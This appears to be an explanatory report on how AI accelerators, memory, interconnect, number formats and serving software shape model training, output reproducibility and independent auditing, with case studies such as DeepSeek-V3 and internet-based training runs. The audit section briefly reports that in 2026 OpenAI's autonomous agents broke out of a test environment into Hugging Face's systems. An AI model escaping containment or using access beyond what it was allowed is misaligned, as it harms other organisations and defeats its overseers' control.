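# Hardware choices in AI development and their effect on safety evaluation, reproducibility and independent auditing

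## What hardware does a large AI model run on, and what does an audit of one involve?

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, run on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic these models need. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). An accelerator's speed, memory and connections to other chips limit the size of the model a developer can train, and the details of its arithmetic slightly affect the finished model's output. To test a model or check a claim about it, an outside auditor needs machines that can run it or permission to use the developer's.

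A lot of software runs between the chip and the user, and what an outside tester can learn depends on the access the developer grants. The chip, the software and the access can each change the outcome of a test, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Weights, training and inference

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is a stack of layers, each made up mostly of matrices, or large tables of numbers. These numbers are the model's weights. During training, the developer repeatedly runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual token, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Inference means using the finished model, with its weights fixed.

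Training and running a large AI model both consist largely of matrix multiplication, which is a long series of multiplications and additions. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The usual measure of a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

Training takes far more memory than inference. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, uses the example of Llama 2, an older Meta model with 13 billion weights. Inference needs one copy of the weights, which takes 26 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes per weight. Training might take 40 GB for the weights, 100 GB for the running statistics that the training procedure keeps about each weight, and around 2.5 terabytes (TB) for activations, the intermediate results it reuses to calculate corrections to the weights.

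### The limits of an accelerator

*How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes a modern GPU as a group of cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, connected to fast memory. This description also roughly fits Google's and Amazon's chips. One limit that matters is how fast the cores calculate. Another is how much data the accelerator memory holds and how quickly it can send that data to the cores.

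For Nvidia's H100 GPU, How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* gives a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP per second, of which users normally get 80 to 85%, and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second. Google's TPU v6e has nearly the same peak speed, 910 trillion FLOP per second, with less than half the bandwidth. Two simple divisions then give a rough running time for any piece of work:

- time for arithmetic = FLOP required ÷ FLOP per second
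- time for moving data = bytes to move ÷ bytes per second

A chip can usually do both at once, so the longer of the two sets the pace.

Suppose a single H100 runs the 13-billion-weight Llama for one user. Each new token takes about two FLOP per weight, or 26 billion in all, which the cores can finish in 0.03 milliseconds at peak speed. But the chip also has to read all 26 GB of weights from memory, which takes nearly 8 milliseconds, so the cores are idle more than 99% of the time. Processing many users' requests together, as a batch, reduces this idle time because each reading of the weights serves all of them. On the textbook's estimate, an H100 needs a batch of about 300 tokens before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Training rarely has this problem, because the developer runs a very large amount of text through the same weights at once.

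The third limit is the interconnect, the links that carry data between accelerators. It matters once a model is too large for one chip. Google's TPU v6e has 32 GB of memory, which, as Sail Research points out, barely holds a model of 16 billion weights, so even a medium-sized model of 31 billion has to be split across several chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system joins 72 GPUs with links of 1,800 GB per second, which is fast for a link but much slower than the GPUs' own memory. Traffic between separate servers is slower still.

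### From a prompt to an answer

Memory use and speed both depend on the number format, meaning how many bits the machine uses to store each number. Numbers with fewer bits take less space and less time to read, and many chips also calculate faster with them. But they are less precise, because the machine must round each number to the nearest value the format can express. The sizes for a model with 13 billion weights are as follows.

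| Number format | Bits per number | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 52 GB |
| BF16 | 16 | 26 GB |
| FP8 | 8 | 13 GB |
| FP4 | 4 | 6.5 GB |

Quantization means storing or running a trained model in a smaller number format than the original. Chip makers encourage it. Nvidia, for example, advertises FP8 and FP4 support as a main source of the GB200's speed.

Chips run small programs called kernels, each of which carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Engineers write or tune each kernel for a particular type of chip. Above the kernels is the serving software, or inference engine, which loads the model and answers requests. In January 2026, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr counted 200 such engines (*The Silent Hyperparameter*, 2026). Of these, 121 are programs that users install on their own machines, including vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. The rest are commercial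 platforms and routing services, where users have less control over the set-up, or none.

When a request arrives, the serving software splits the prompt into tokens and batches the request with other people's. The accelerator processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, and saves some intermediate results for every token in a store called the KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. The pass produces a score for each token in the model's vocabulary (Llama 2 has 32,000 of them), and the software converts these scores into probabilities. If a setting called temperature is zero, the software picks the most probable token. Otherwise it picks one at random, weighted by probability. The new token is added to the text, and the accelerator runs the model again for that token alone. *Framing LLM Inference* describes this loop repeating until the model produces a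 stop token or reaches a length limit.

The KV cache can take up a lot of memory. For Llama 2, *How To Scale Your Model* puts it at 6.7 GB for a single request of 8,192 tokens. The weights and the caches for eight such requests take up about 80 GB. With 32 requests, the total is about 240 GB, which is more than the 128 GB that eight of Google's TPU v5e chips have between them. Newer models use smaller caches, partly for this reason. Batching makes better use of the weights, as the research institute imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* explains, but each request still needs its own cache.

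Different chips and kernels round their sums slightly differently, which sometimes changes which token the model outputs when two are almost equally likely. Since each token depends on all the earlier ones, a different token early in an answer can alter the rest of it.

A software fault can change a model's output without changing its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such a fault in the service behind Claude, the company's family of models. Anthropic computes next-token probabilities in BF16. It spreads each model over tens of chips or more, so finding the most probable tokens requires coordinating data between chips. In August 2025, a change to the code that picks tokens exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for Google's chips. The bug sometimes dropped the most probable token from the candidates, but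 only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

### One model, many chips

Engineers split a large model across accelerators in several ways, and big systems combine them.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips. If two chips each multiply half of a matrix, each ends up with a partial sum for every entry in the result, and the chips must exchange these sums and add them. This happens many times as data passes through the model, so the method needs fast links. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next chip. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* argues that in practice the only reason to prefer this to running complete copies of the model side by side is that the model would not otherwise fit in memory. Expert parallelism suits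 models whose layers contain many separate sub-networks, or "experts", of which each token uses only a few. The experts are placed on different chips, and each token is sent to the chips that hold the experts it uses.

Nvidia's GPUs lead the AI chip market, and AMD also sells GPUs. Google makes tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon makes Trainium chips. In China, Huawei makes the Ascend series, and Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon have their own designs. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found that Nvidia was dominant among American and Chinese developers that name their training chips, but they found no indication of which chip was used for more than 40% of the popular models they examined.

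A model's weights are a file of numbers that a developer can move from one family of chips to another, though each family needs its own kernels. The chips that train a model can therefore differ from the ones that serve it to users. Ríos and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 model on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips and serves it on Huawei's Ascend 950. In 2025 Semafor reported that Anthropic had trained its earlier Claude models on Google's and Nvidia's chips. By September of that year, the company was serving Claude on Amazon's Trainium as well as on Google's and Nvidia's chips, and said it aimed to give users the same quality on all three. Anthropic (2026) says it now trains and runs Claude on all three families and matches each job to the chip that suits it best, but it does not disclose which chips trained which model.

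### Benchmarks, safety evaluations and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of school mathematics problems, and GPQA of difficult science questions. A safety evaluation tests whether a model does harmful things, or whether someone could make it do them. It may have the same format as a benchmark. JailbreakBench, for example, is also a fixed set of prompts, but they test whether a user can get a model to answer requests that it should refuse.

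*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that what the organisation says is accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. The paper distinguishes two activities within an audit. Evaluation measures the properties of a system or of the company that runs it, while verification establishes whether a particular claim is true, such as how much compute a developer says it used in training. A test score alone cannot settle a claim like that, so the auditor needs records or some way of checking the computation itself. An independent auditor is one from outside the developer.

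What an auditor can learn about a model depends heavily on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model prompts and read its outputs. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal activations; Brundage and colleagues also include its architecture and training data. There are many levels of access in between. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a sequence that starts with the output alone, adds the probabilities of the words, and then adds the model's layers one at a time, from last to first. It treats the number of queries an auditor may make and the computing power available for analysing the answers as separate resources.

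Companies have reasons to limit auditors' access, including trade secrets and users' privacy, and auditors may get little of it even when the stakes are high. In 2026, autonomous agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers then carried out what Goyal and colleagues call the sole external investigation. They worked under restrictions that more accelerators would not have lifted. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

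Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine it, but to run it, an auditor has to find machines with enough memory and choose the number format and serving software. An auditor of a closed model avoids the expense of those machines, and the developer chooses the format and software.

Hardware therefore limits what a developer can build, since the weights and working data must fit in memory and reach the processor cores quickly enough. It also affects what a test measures, because every score comes from a model running on a particular chip, with particular serving software and a particular number format. Finally, it helps determine who can check the result, either by running the model again or by verifying a computation done on someone else's machines.

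## How do chips, memory and interconnect decide which models can be trained?

Training takes more memory than inference because the chips have to hold several numbers for every weight. In mixed-precision training, the usual method, the chips do most arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, while the software keeps a more exact 32-bit copy of the weights so that small adjustments aren't lost to rounding. For each weight, the chips compute a gradient, which is the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error on the current text. An optimiser then calculates how far to move the weight. Adam, one of the most popular optimisers, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares.

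*ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into memory, put the total at 16 bytes per weight. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks it down as follows.

| Stored for each weight | Number format | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weight | FP16 | 2 |
| Gradient | FP16 | 2 |
| Exact copy of the weight | FP32 | 4 |
| Adam's two running averages | FP32 | 8 |
| Total | | 16 |

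A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 70 billion × 16 bytes, or about 1.12 TB. That would fill fourteen 80 GB accelerators and leave no room for activations, so a real run needs more. Much smaller models have the same problem. *ZeRO* reports that GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights take only 3 GB, yet developers could not train the model on a single 32 GB GPU with standard software. Under the 16-byte rule, training takes 24 GB, and activations and other working data use up the remaining 8 GB.

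The multiplier depends on the formats and copies a developer chooses. For example, the Llama 2 figures in the previous section come to about 11 bytes per weight before activations. But an auditor who wants to retrain all of a model's weights, perhaps to see whether its safety training is easy to undo, should expect to need about eight times the memory the weights use at inference.

### Why splitting a model makes the interconnect the limit

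Suppose fourteen accelerators each store a fourteenth of the 70-billion-weight model, and each trains on different text. At every step, each chip has to collect the weights it doesn't store. The chips then have to add up their gradients and send each chip the part of the total it needs. For N chips and T bytes of data, *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* gives the cost of each of these exchanges as:

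- bytes each chip sends and receives = (N − 1) ÷ N × T

Here T is 140 GB, because the weights and the gradients each take two bytes per parameter. Each exchange moves 130 GB per chip, so the two exchanges together move 260 GB per chip. At 200 GB per second, a typical speed between GPUs in one server, they take 1.3 seconds. At 50 GB per second, the speed of one fast network adapter between servers, they take 5.2 seconds.

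Adding chips doesn't help with this. Doubling their number halves each chip's share of the arithmetic for a given amount of text, but the data each one sends stays almost the same, because it is proportional to (N − 1) ÷ N, which approaches 1 as N grows. Past some point, the chips spend more time waiting for data than calculating. Tensor parallelism demands even more of the interconnect because the chips exchange partial sums frequently.

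Delays and breakdowns matter as well as bandwidth. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, describes what ordinary large-scale training assumes: delays of a few millionths of a second between chips, links of hundreds of gigabits per second, and chips working in lockstep. No step can finish until every chip has finished its part, so one slow or broken chip holds up all the others. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty GPUs or memory. Developers cope by saving their progress often and keeping spare servers ready. This is partly why training a very large model requires the ability to run a data centre as well as the money for the chips.

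### The hardware lottery

A design that consists mostly of large matrix multiplications and sends little data between chips trains faster and more cheaply than one that does not, even if the slower design would have made a better model. Sara Hooker named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). A research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

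Her main example is the neural network itself. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising. Hooker blames much of this delay on the ordinary processors of the time, which handled instructions one after another and had a narrow channel to memory. GPUs, developed for video games and animation, were much better at doing many simple operations at once, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

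Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, programming languages that were good for writing logical rules but awkward for building neural networks.

Hooker also describes capsule networks, a design that may be losing out now. These image classifiers are meant to better recognize objects seen from unusual angles. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but perform far worse on GPUs and TPUs because they rely on operations other than matrix multiplication. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the same argument to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its operations suit GPUs very well, so it was quick to train. This attracted better tools and more investment, which made it even easier to use. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't prove any alternative was better.

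The strongest objection is that hardware also follows successful ideas. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) traces the history of image-generating models and concludes that chips repeatedly adapted to choices researchers had already made, rather than guiding that history. Nvidia's 2022 Hopper generation, which includes the H100, had special circuits and number formats for transformers, and the later Blackwell generation went further. Hooker herself concedes that hardware is in many ways catching up with research.

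But the objection explains how chips help an established idea better than it explains how a new one becomes established. On Hooker's figures, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million, takes two or three years to develop, and is profitable only if people keep using it for more than three years. Chip makers therefore back ideas that already have customers. The early history of image generators also fits her account. *Vision-centric generative AI models* notes that the early ones ran well on GPUs only because their arithmetic happened to suit the hardware. Both sides rely on historical examples, and, as Hooker admits, nobody can rerun the history with different chips.

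### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a more direct test, because its developers explained how the chips influenced their decisions. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes training the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs, in servers of eight. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia altered to comply with export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same company, explains that the H800's NVLink connections, which join the GPUs within a server, run at 400 GB per second instead of the H100's 900, counting both directions. To compensate, DeepSeek gave every server eight fast network adapters.

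The weaker links made tensor parallelism inefficient, so DeepSeek did not use it in training and chose a mixture-of-experts design instead. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion of them for each token. One shared expert handles every token, and a small gating module picks eight more from 256. Zhao and colleagues put the computation at about 250 billion FLOP per token. A dense model, which uses all of its weights for every token, needs 394 billion FLOP per token if it has 72 billion weights and 2,448 billion if it has 405 billion.

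This saves arithmetic but not memory. All 671 billion weights still have to be stored, and at 16 bytes each they would take 10.7 TB, enough to fill the memory of 134 accelerators with 80 GB each. DeepSeek reduced the total by keeping Adam's running averages in BF16, and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers.

The design also creates a lot of traffic, as tokens travel to their experts and the results travel back. DeepSeek found that communication would take about as long as computation. Its engineers wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that has the chips calculate on one portion of the data while another portion is in transit. They also changed how the model chooses its experts:

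1. DeepSeek divides the 256 experts into eight groups of 32 and places each group on one server.
2. For each token, the gating module gives every expert a score.
3. The software adds up the two highest scores on each server and keeps the four servers with the highest totals.
4. It picks the eight best experts on those four servers.

The token crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink, which is three to four times as fast as a network adapter, then carries it to the right GPUs inside. Network traffic therefore depends on the number of servers each token is sent to, and the rule reduces the maximum from eight to four. As a result, an expert with one of the eight highest scores can go unused because its server was not selected. Since V3 learned its weights under this rule, the layout of DeepSeek's data centre helped to determine what each expert learned.

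The hardware also influenced the choice of number format. An H800 can in theory multiply matrices twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, so DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the multiplications. According to Zhao and colleagues, no open model of this size had been trained this way before. FP8 covers a narrow range of values, so a single unusually large number can force the software to scale down all the others until they lose precision. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small blocks, of 128 values for activations and 128 by 128 for weights, so that an outlier would affect only its own block. It kept BF16 or FP32 for the parts of the model most sensitive to rounding, including the gating module.

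The H800 also loses precision when it adds up FP8 products, because it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In DeepSeek's test on two random matrices, with 4,096 products in each sum, this produced errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek's kernels avoid this by moving the partial total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. A lab that used the same GPUs without this software fix would have got less accurate sums.

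Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU hours, or about 54 days on the 2,048 GPUs. Training as a whole took 2.788 million GPU hours, which comes to $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour. That widely quoted cost leaves out all earlier research and trial runs.

By DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as the leading closed models of late 2024, so restricted chips did not stop a developer from training a strong model. But this result does not show how much the restrictions hindered DeepSeek. DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 on two smaller models and found that the training loss, a measure of prediction error, differed by less than 0.25%. Zhao and colleagues say that thorough comparisons at full size were too expensive, so there is no V3 with unrestricted routing or BF16 arithmetic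 to compare with the original. The restrictions also limited the number of GPUs. DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384, but the company installed just over 2,000 because of what the paper calls policy and regulatory constraints.

Interconnect may matter even more for reasoning models. Developers train these models partly by having them write many long answers, so inference speed limits training speed. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a V3-type model could produce at most 67 tokens per second for each user over their network, compared with about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. They have not tested these theoretical limits.

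Their paper ends with requests to chip makers, including more precise running totals and built-in scaling of small blocks. Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer a form of this block scaling. The model's developers worked around the missing feature before chips that had it came out, which gives some support to the objection to Hooker.

Huawei's engineers have made similar adjustments for the company's Ascend chips. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, frequently used experts can overload some chips while others sit idle. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes a model that groups its experts to even out the work, which reduced the imbalance between chips by more than half. The engineers also added two empty layers to the model's 48 so that it would divide more evenly into pipeline stages.

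### Which chips trained which models

Developers' reports are the best evidence about training chips, but many developers publish nothing about them. Ríos and colleagues searched the documentation of the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face for telltale words, such as the name of Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, and had a language model judge the unclear cases. Of the 3,876 models they could classify, 1,581 showed signs of Nvidia chips. These counts are approximate, because some of the signs may come from instructions for running a model and not from its training. Closed models are no better documented. Epoch AI's database of notable models gives the training hardware for only 38% of them, and some of those entries do not come from the developers.

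The following table separates what developers have stated from what others have reported.

| Model or developer | Training chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Nvidia H800 | DeepSeek's technical report |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Nvidia and Huawei Ascend | Press reports |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei Ascend | Its developers' report |
| Zhipu AI | Huawei Ascend, for at least one model | Zhipu's documentation, according to Ríos and colleagues |
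| Amazon Nova Pro | Amazon Trainium and Nvidia | Epoch AI's database |
| Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Huawei Ascend and Nvidia | Epoch AI's database |
| Claude | Nvidia, Google TPU and Amazon Trainium | Anthropic's statement, with no breakdown by model |

DeepSeek-V4 is the most important uncertain case, because if it was trained on Ascend chips, a leading Chinese developer no longer depends entirely on Nvidia for training. But Ríos and colleagues found nothing about Ascend training in DeepSeek's model cards or technical reports. They add that some information about Chinese developers' use of Ascend appears only in Chinese-language announcements. Zhipu AI was the only notable lab whose own training documents they could link to Ascend chips.

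There is firmer evidence that Ascend chips can train a large model at all. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a large mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 of them and claims results comparable to DeepSeek R1's. The engineers simulated the hardware to choose the model's dimensions, which avoided expensive trial runs. During training, the chips achieved 30% of their peak arithmetic speed. DeepSeek reports 39% or 44% for V3 on Nvidia's H800, depending on how one counts the operations. These figures can't be used to rank the chips, because the two companies may have counted differently and a percentage of peak speed doesn't show how fast a chip is.

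Much of the evidence on TPUs comes from Google, which trains its models on its own chips. Ríos and colleagues found only a few other developers that disclosed using TPUs. An auditor who wants to know which chips were used to train a particular closed model will usually have to ask the developer.

### Training over distant sites

If fast links are so expensive, developers might try to manage without them. Over a home-style internet connection that can upload 110 megabits per second, the 260 GB exchange described above would take more than five hours, and ordinary training repeats it at every step. The most influential solution, DiLoCo, makes the exchanges much rarer. As *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes it, each round has four stages:

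1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with, and the system averages these differences over all the sites.
4. An outer optimiser treats the average as a gradient and uses it to update the shared model.

If H is 100, the sites communicate about a hundredth as often. But their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the average of those copies can be worse than you would expect from any one of them. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* treats this loss of quality as the method's main limitation, though it also cites results in which DiLoCo matched or beat ordinary training for the same amount of computation.

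In DiLoCo's original form, all the sites still have to wait for the slowest. A team at Google removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). A central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, weights each update by how much text the group has processed, and leaves out failed groups. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each broke down once a year on average, ordinary training that could drop faulty chips spent 40% of its time on useful work, while a system of 16 independent groups spent 86%. These figures come from a model of how chips fail, and the real experiments used only thousands of chips. Google already has the data centres and wanted to make very large systems more reliable, which is a different aim from that of most DiLoCo projects.

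In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a dense model of 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens without a data centre, using ordinary internet connections. In March 2026 they described it as the largest collaborative training run of its kind, in both model size and computation. Anyone with suitable machines could join, and at least 70 participants contributed during the run, with a maximum of 20 in any one round. An automatic validator chose which contributions to include. It ran quick checks on all of them, but in each round it tested only some participants' contributions to see whether they improved the model. It used these tests to keep a running ranking of participants.

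Participants exchanged updates after every 30 steps, and the software made these updates more than 146 times smaller before sending them. From every block of 4,096 numbers, it sent only the 64 largest, using two bits for the value of each. It added what it had left out to the next round's update, so that small changes would eventually get through. Each round took 20 minutes of computation and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run that trained a model with 10 billion weights, the figure was about 82%, even though participants exchanged updates less than a third as often.

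Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, including HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Its MMLU score is a large improvement on the 32.7% of INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet. But Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far behind today's best models. Judging by Zhao and colleagues' figures for computation per token, DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took over eight times as much computation as Covenant-72B's.

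Covenant-72B worked around the interconnect limit between sites, but the memory limit remained. Every participant had to hold the complete model and the values that training stores for each weight, which take up about 1.15 TB by the 16-byte rule, plus a record of what earlier updates had left out. Lidin and colleagues therefore expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, joined by fast links, and moved data out of GPU memory whenever the chips didn't need it. Few individuals own such a machine. The run shows that about 20 well-equipped groups in different places can train a mid-sized model together, but not that anyone with a computer can take part.

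Training is harder on smaller or mixed machines. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) presents a system for GPUs of different types at scattered sites, and its experiments stop at one billion weights. It suggests that reaching 70 billion will take new strategies and proposes mixture-of-experts models, because each site would need less memory and arithmetic. But tokens would then have to cross the internet to reach experts at other sites. DeepSeek had to restrict that kind of traffic even between servers in the same building.

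## Why does the same model give different outputs on different hardware?

Two machines can load the same weights, receive the same prompt and still write different answers, even at temperature zero, when the software always picks the most probable token. The differences start with rounding. A BF16 number has eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 the format can express only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 should give 257, which lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties turns it back into 256. The total of three numbers then depends on which two the machine adds first:

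- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Unlike ordinary addition, the floating-point addition that computers use for numbers like these is not associative, meaning that the way the numbers are grouped can change the total.

Real kernels usually avoid an error this large. They multiply BF16 numbers but keep the running total in FP32, whose 24 significant bits make each rounding step 65,536 times finer. Some error still remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, takes eight numbers that should sum to zero and adds them in 10,000 random orders. Even with 64-bit numbers, which are far more precise than FP32, this gives 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

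Small differences can also grow again. After each large multiplication, the chip normally rounds the FP32 totals back to BF16 before the next stage. This erases most tiny differences but enlarges those between totals on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, two totals near 1.0039 that differ by less than a millionth can round to 1 and 1.0078. The next layer then starts from slightly different numbers, and its own sums add further differences.

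### The chip's own arithmetic

Most of a model's arithmetic happens in matrix units, the parts of an accelerator that multiply small blocks of numbers. Nvidia calls its versions tensor cores. The IEEE 754 standard fixes the exact result of every individual floating-point addition, but these units do not follow it. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, suggest that the reason is cost, because a compliant unit would need extra circuitry to round after every step, and AI models tolerate small errors. With 16-bit inputs and an FP32 total, a tensor core works as follows:

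1. It multiplies several pairs of numbers exactly.
2. It lines up the products and the running total with the largest of them.
3. It cuts off every digit beyond a fixed number of binary places.
4. It adds what is left in one go and cuts the total down to FP32.

The number of products and the number of places depend on the chip.

| Nvidia chip | Products added at once | Binary places kept |
|---|---|---|
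| V100 | 4 | 23 |
| A100, L40S | 8 | 24 |
| H100, H200, B200 | 16 | 25 |

Nvidia does not publish these details. Khattak and Mikaitis worked them out by feeding the chips specially chosen numbers, building a software model of each unit, and correcting the model until it matched the chip on millions of random inputs.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a sum that shows how one binary place can change a result: 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001. The right answer is 0.002. The leading binary digit of 65,504 is worth 2¹⁵, and an A100 keeps 24 places below it, so the smallest amount it can register is 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195. Each 0.001 is smaller than that and is lost, so the A100's answer should be 0. An H100 keeps one more place and can register 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00098. It should cut each 0.001 down to that amount and return about 0.00195.

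Badash and colleagues report an answer of 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. These results are hard to reconcile with the table and with their finding that the two chips' tensor cores have the same structure. They may have named the wrong chip, or the two machines may have run different kernels.

The number format also affects whether two chips give the same output. The B200 matches the H100 exactly for 16-bit inputs, but in FP8 it keeps 25 binary places, while the H100's FP8 circuits keep 13. DeepSeek's engineers had to work around that limited precision when they trained V3 on the H800.

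AMD's matrix units differ from Nvidia's and from one another. In *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) found that the MI100 keeps every digit of its products and rounds only once, at the end. They also found that the next generation treats the very smallest FP16 inputs as zero, while the MI100 does not. They conclude that no software setting can make such units give identical results for the same small matrix product. Software could avoid matrix units, but according to Badash and colleagues, Nvidia's are at least ten times as fast as the chips' general-purpose cores for some calculations.

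Chips also differ in how they compute exponentials, which models use, for example, to turn scores into probabilities. IEEE 754 doesn't fix the result of an exponential, and Nvidia's chips get approximate values from built-in tables. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested these circuits and found results up to two units off in the last binary digit. A given type of chip always makes the same error, but the tables vary with the design. Many models also use sine and cosine to encode each token's position. Software libraries have their own approximations of these functions, and a new version of a library can change some of the results.

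### How software divides up a sum

A single entry in a large matrix product can take thousands of additions, but a matrix unit handles only a small block at a time. Software determines how the remaining additions are grouped.

Kernel libraries, such as Nvidia's cuBLAS, contain many kernels for the same operation and choose one based on the shape of the input, the number format and the chip. A new version of the library may choose a different kernel. When Cankaya moved from Nvidia's CUDA 11.8 to 12.1, the intermediate results of a 7-billion-weight model on an A100 changed by 1 to 5%. Moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing, and Nvidia's release notes for that update list no new kernels for the A100.

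An example from Thinking Machines Lab shows why the shape of the input matters. Suppose a matrix multiplication produces a result with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. A typical kernel divides the result into 64 tiles of 128 by 128 and assigns each tile to one core. An H100 has 132 cores, so more than half would be idle. The library may therefore switch to a kernel that splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts at the end, which is faster but groups the additions differently.

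Batch size changes the shape of the matrices, because every request in a batch adds rows. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a matrix of 2,048 rows by another matrix, then multiplied the first row alone by that same matrix. The two results for that row should have matched, but they differed by as much as 1,669, in sums with individual terms as large as about a million. Running the test again gives the same difference every time.

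Similar choices arise in attention, the operation in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. To generate one token, the chip sums over every entry in the KV cache. If the cache holds 1,000 entries and the software assigns four cores to it, each core sums 250. If the chip is busy with other requests, the software may assign only two cores, with 500 entries each. It also matters whether the software processes a prompt all at once or in several parts. Some kernels sum the cached tokens and the new ones in separate blocks, so the block boundaries depend on how much of the prompt was already cached.

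Tensor parallelism also affects how additions are grouped, because the chips have to add up their partial sums. A model on four chips therefore groups its additions differently from the same model on two. Pipeline parallelism has no such effect, because it never splits a sum. Cankaya ran Mistral Small 3 with pipeline parallelism on one, two and four A100s and got identical results.

### Repeatable differences and true randomness

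The effects described so far are repeatable, because the same chip, kernel and batch size produce the same rounding errors each time. With atomic addition, two identical runs can give different totals. Many cores add their results to one shared total, each as soon as it finishes. The hardware ensures that every result is included, but the order of addition depends on which core finishes first, and that can change with memory traffic or the temperature of the chip.

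Many explanations of unpredictable model output blame this kind of race between cores. For example, Yuan, Li and colleagues wrote in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025) that the order of addition depends on how a GPU schedules its threads, the small streams of work it runs in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab quotes their paper and argues that this explanation is mostly wrong. Its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, with thousands of threads running at once, and the results were identical in every bit. They also point out that inference usually involves no atomic additions, because library developers have found other ways to combine results with little loss of speed.

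On their account, the server is deterministic, because the same set of requests would always produce the same answers. But a user controls only one of those requests. The number of other people using the service changes from moment to moment, and the batch size, choice of kernel and rounding change with it, so the result looks random to the user. This would also happen on a service that used TPUs or ordinary processors.

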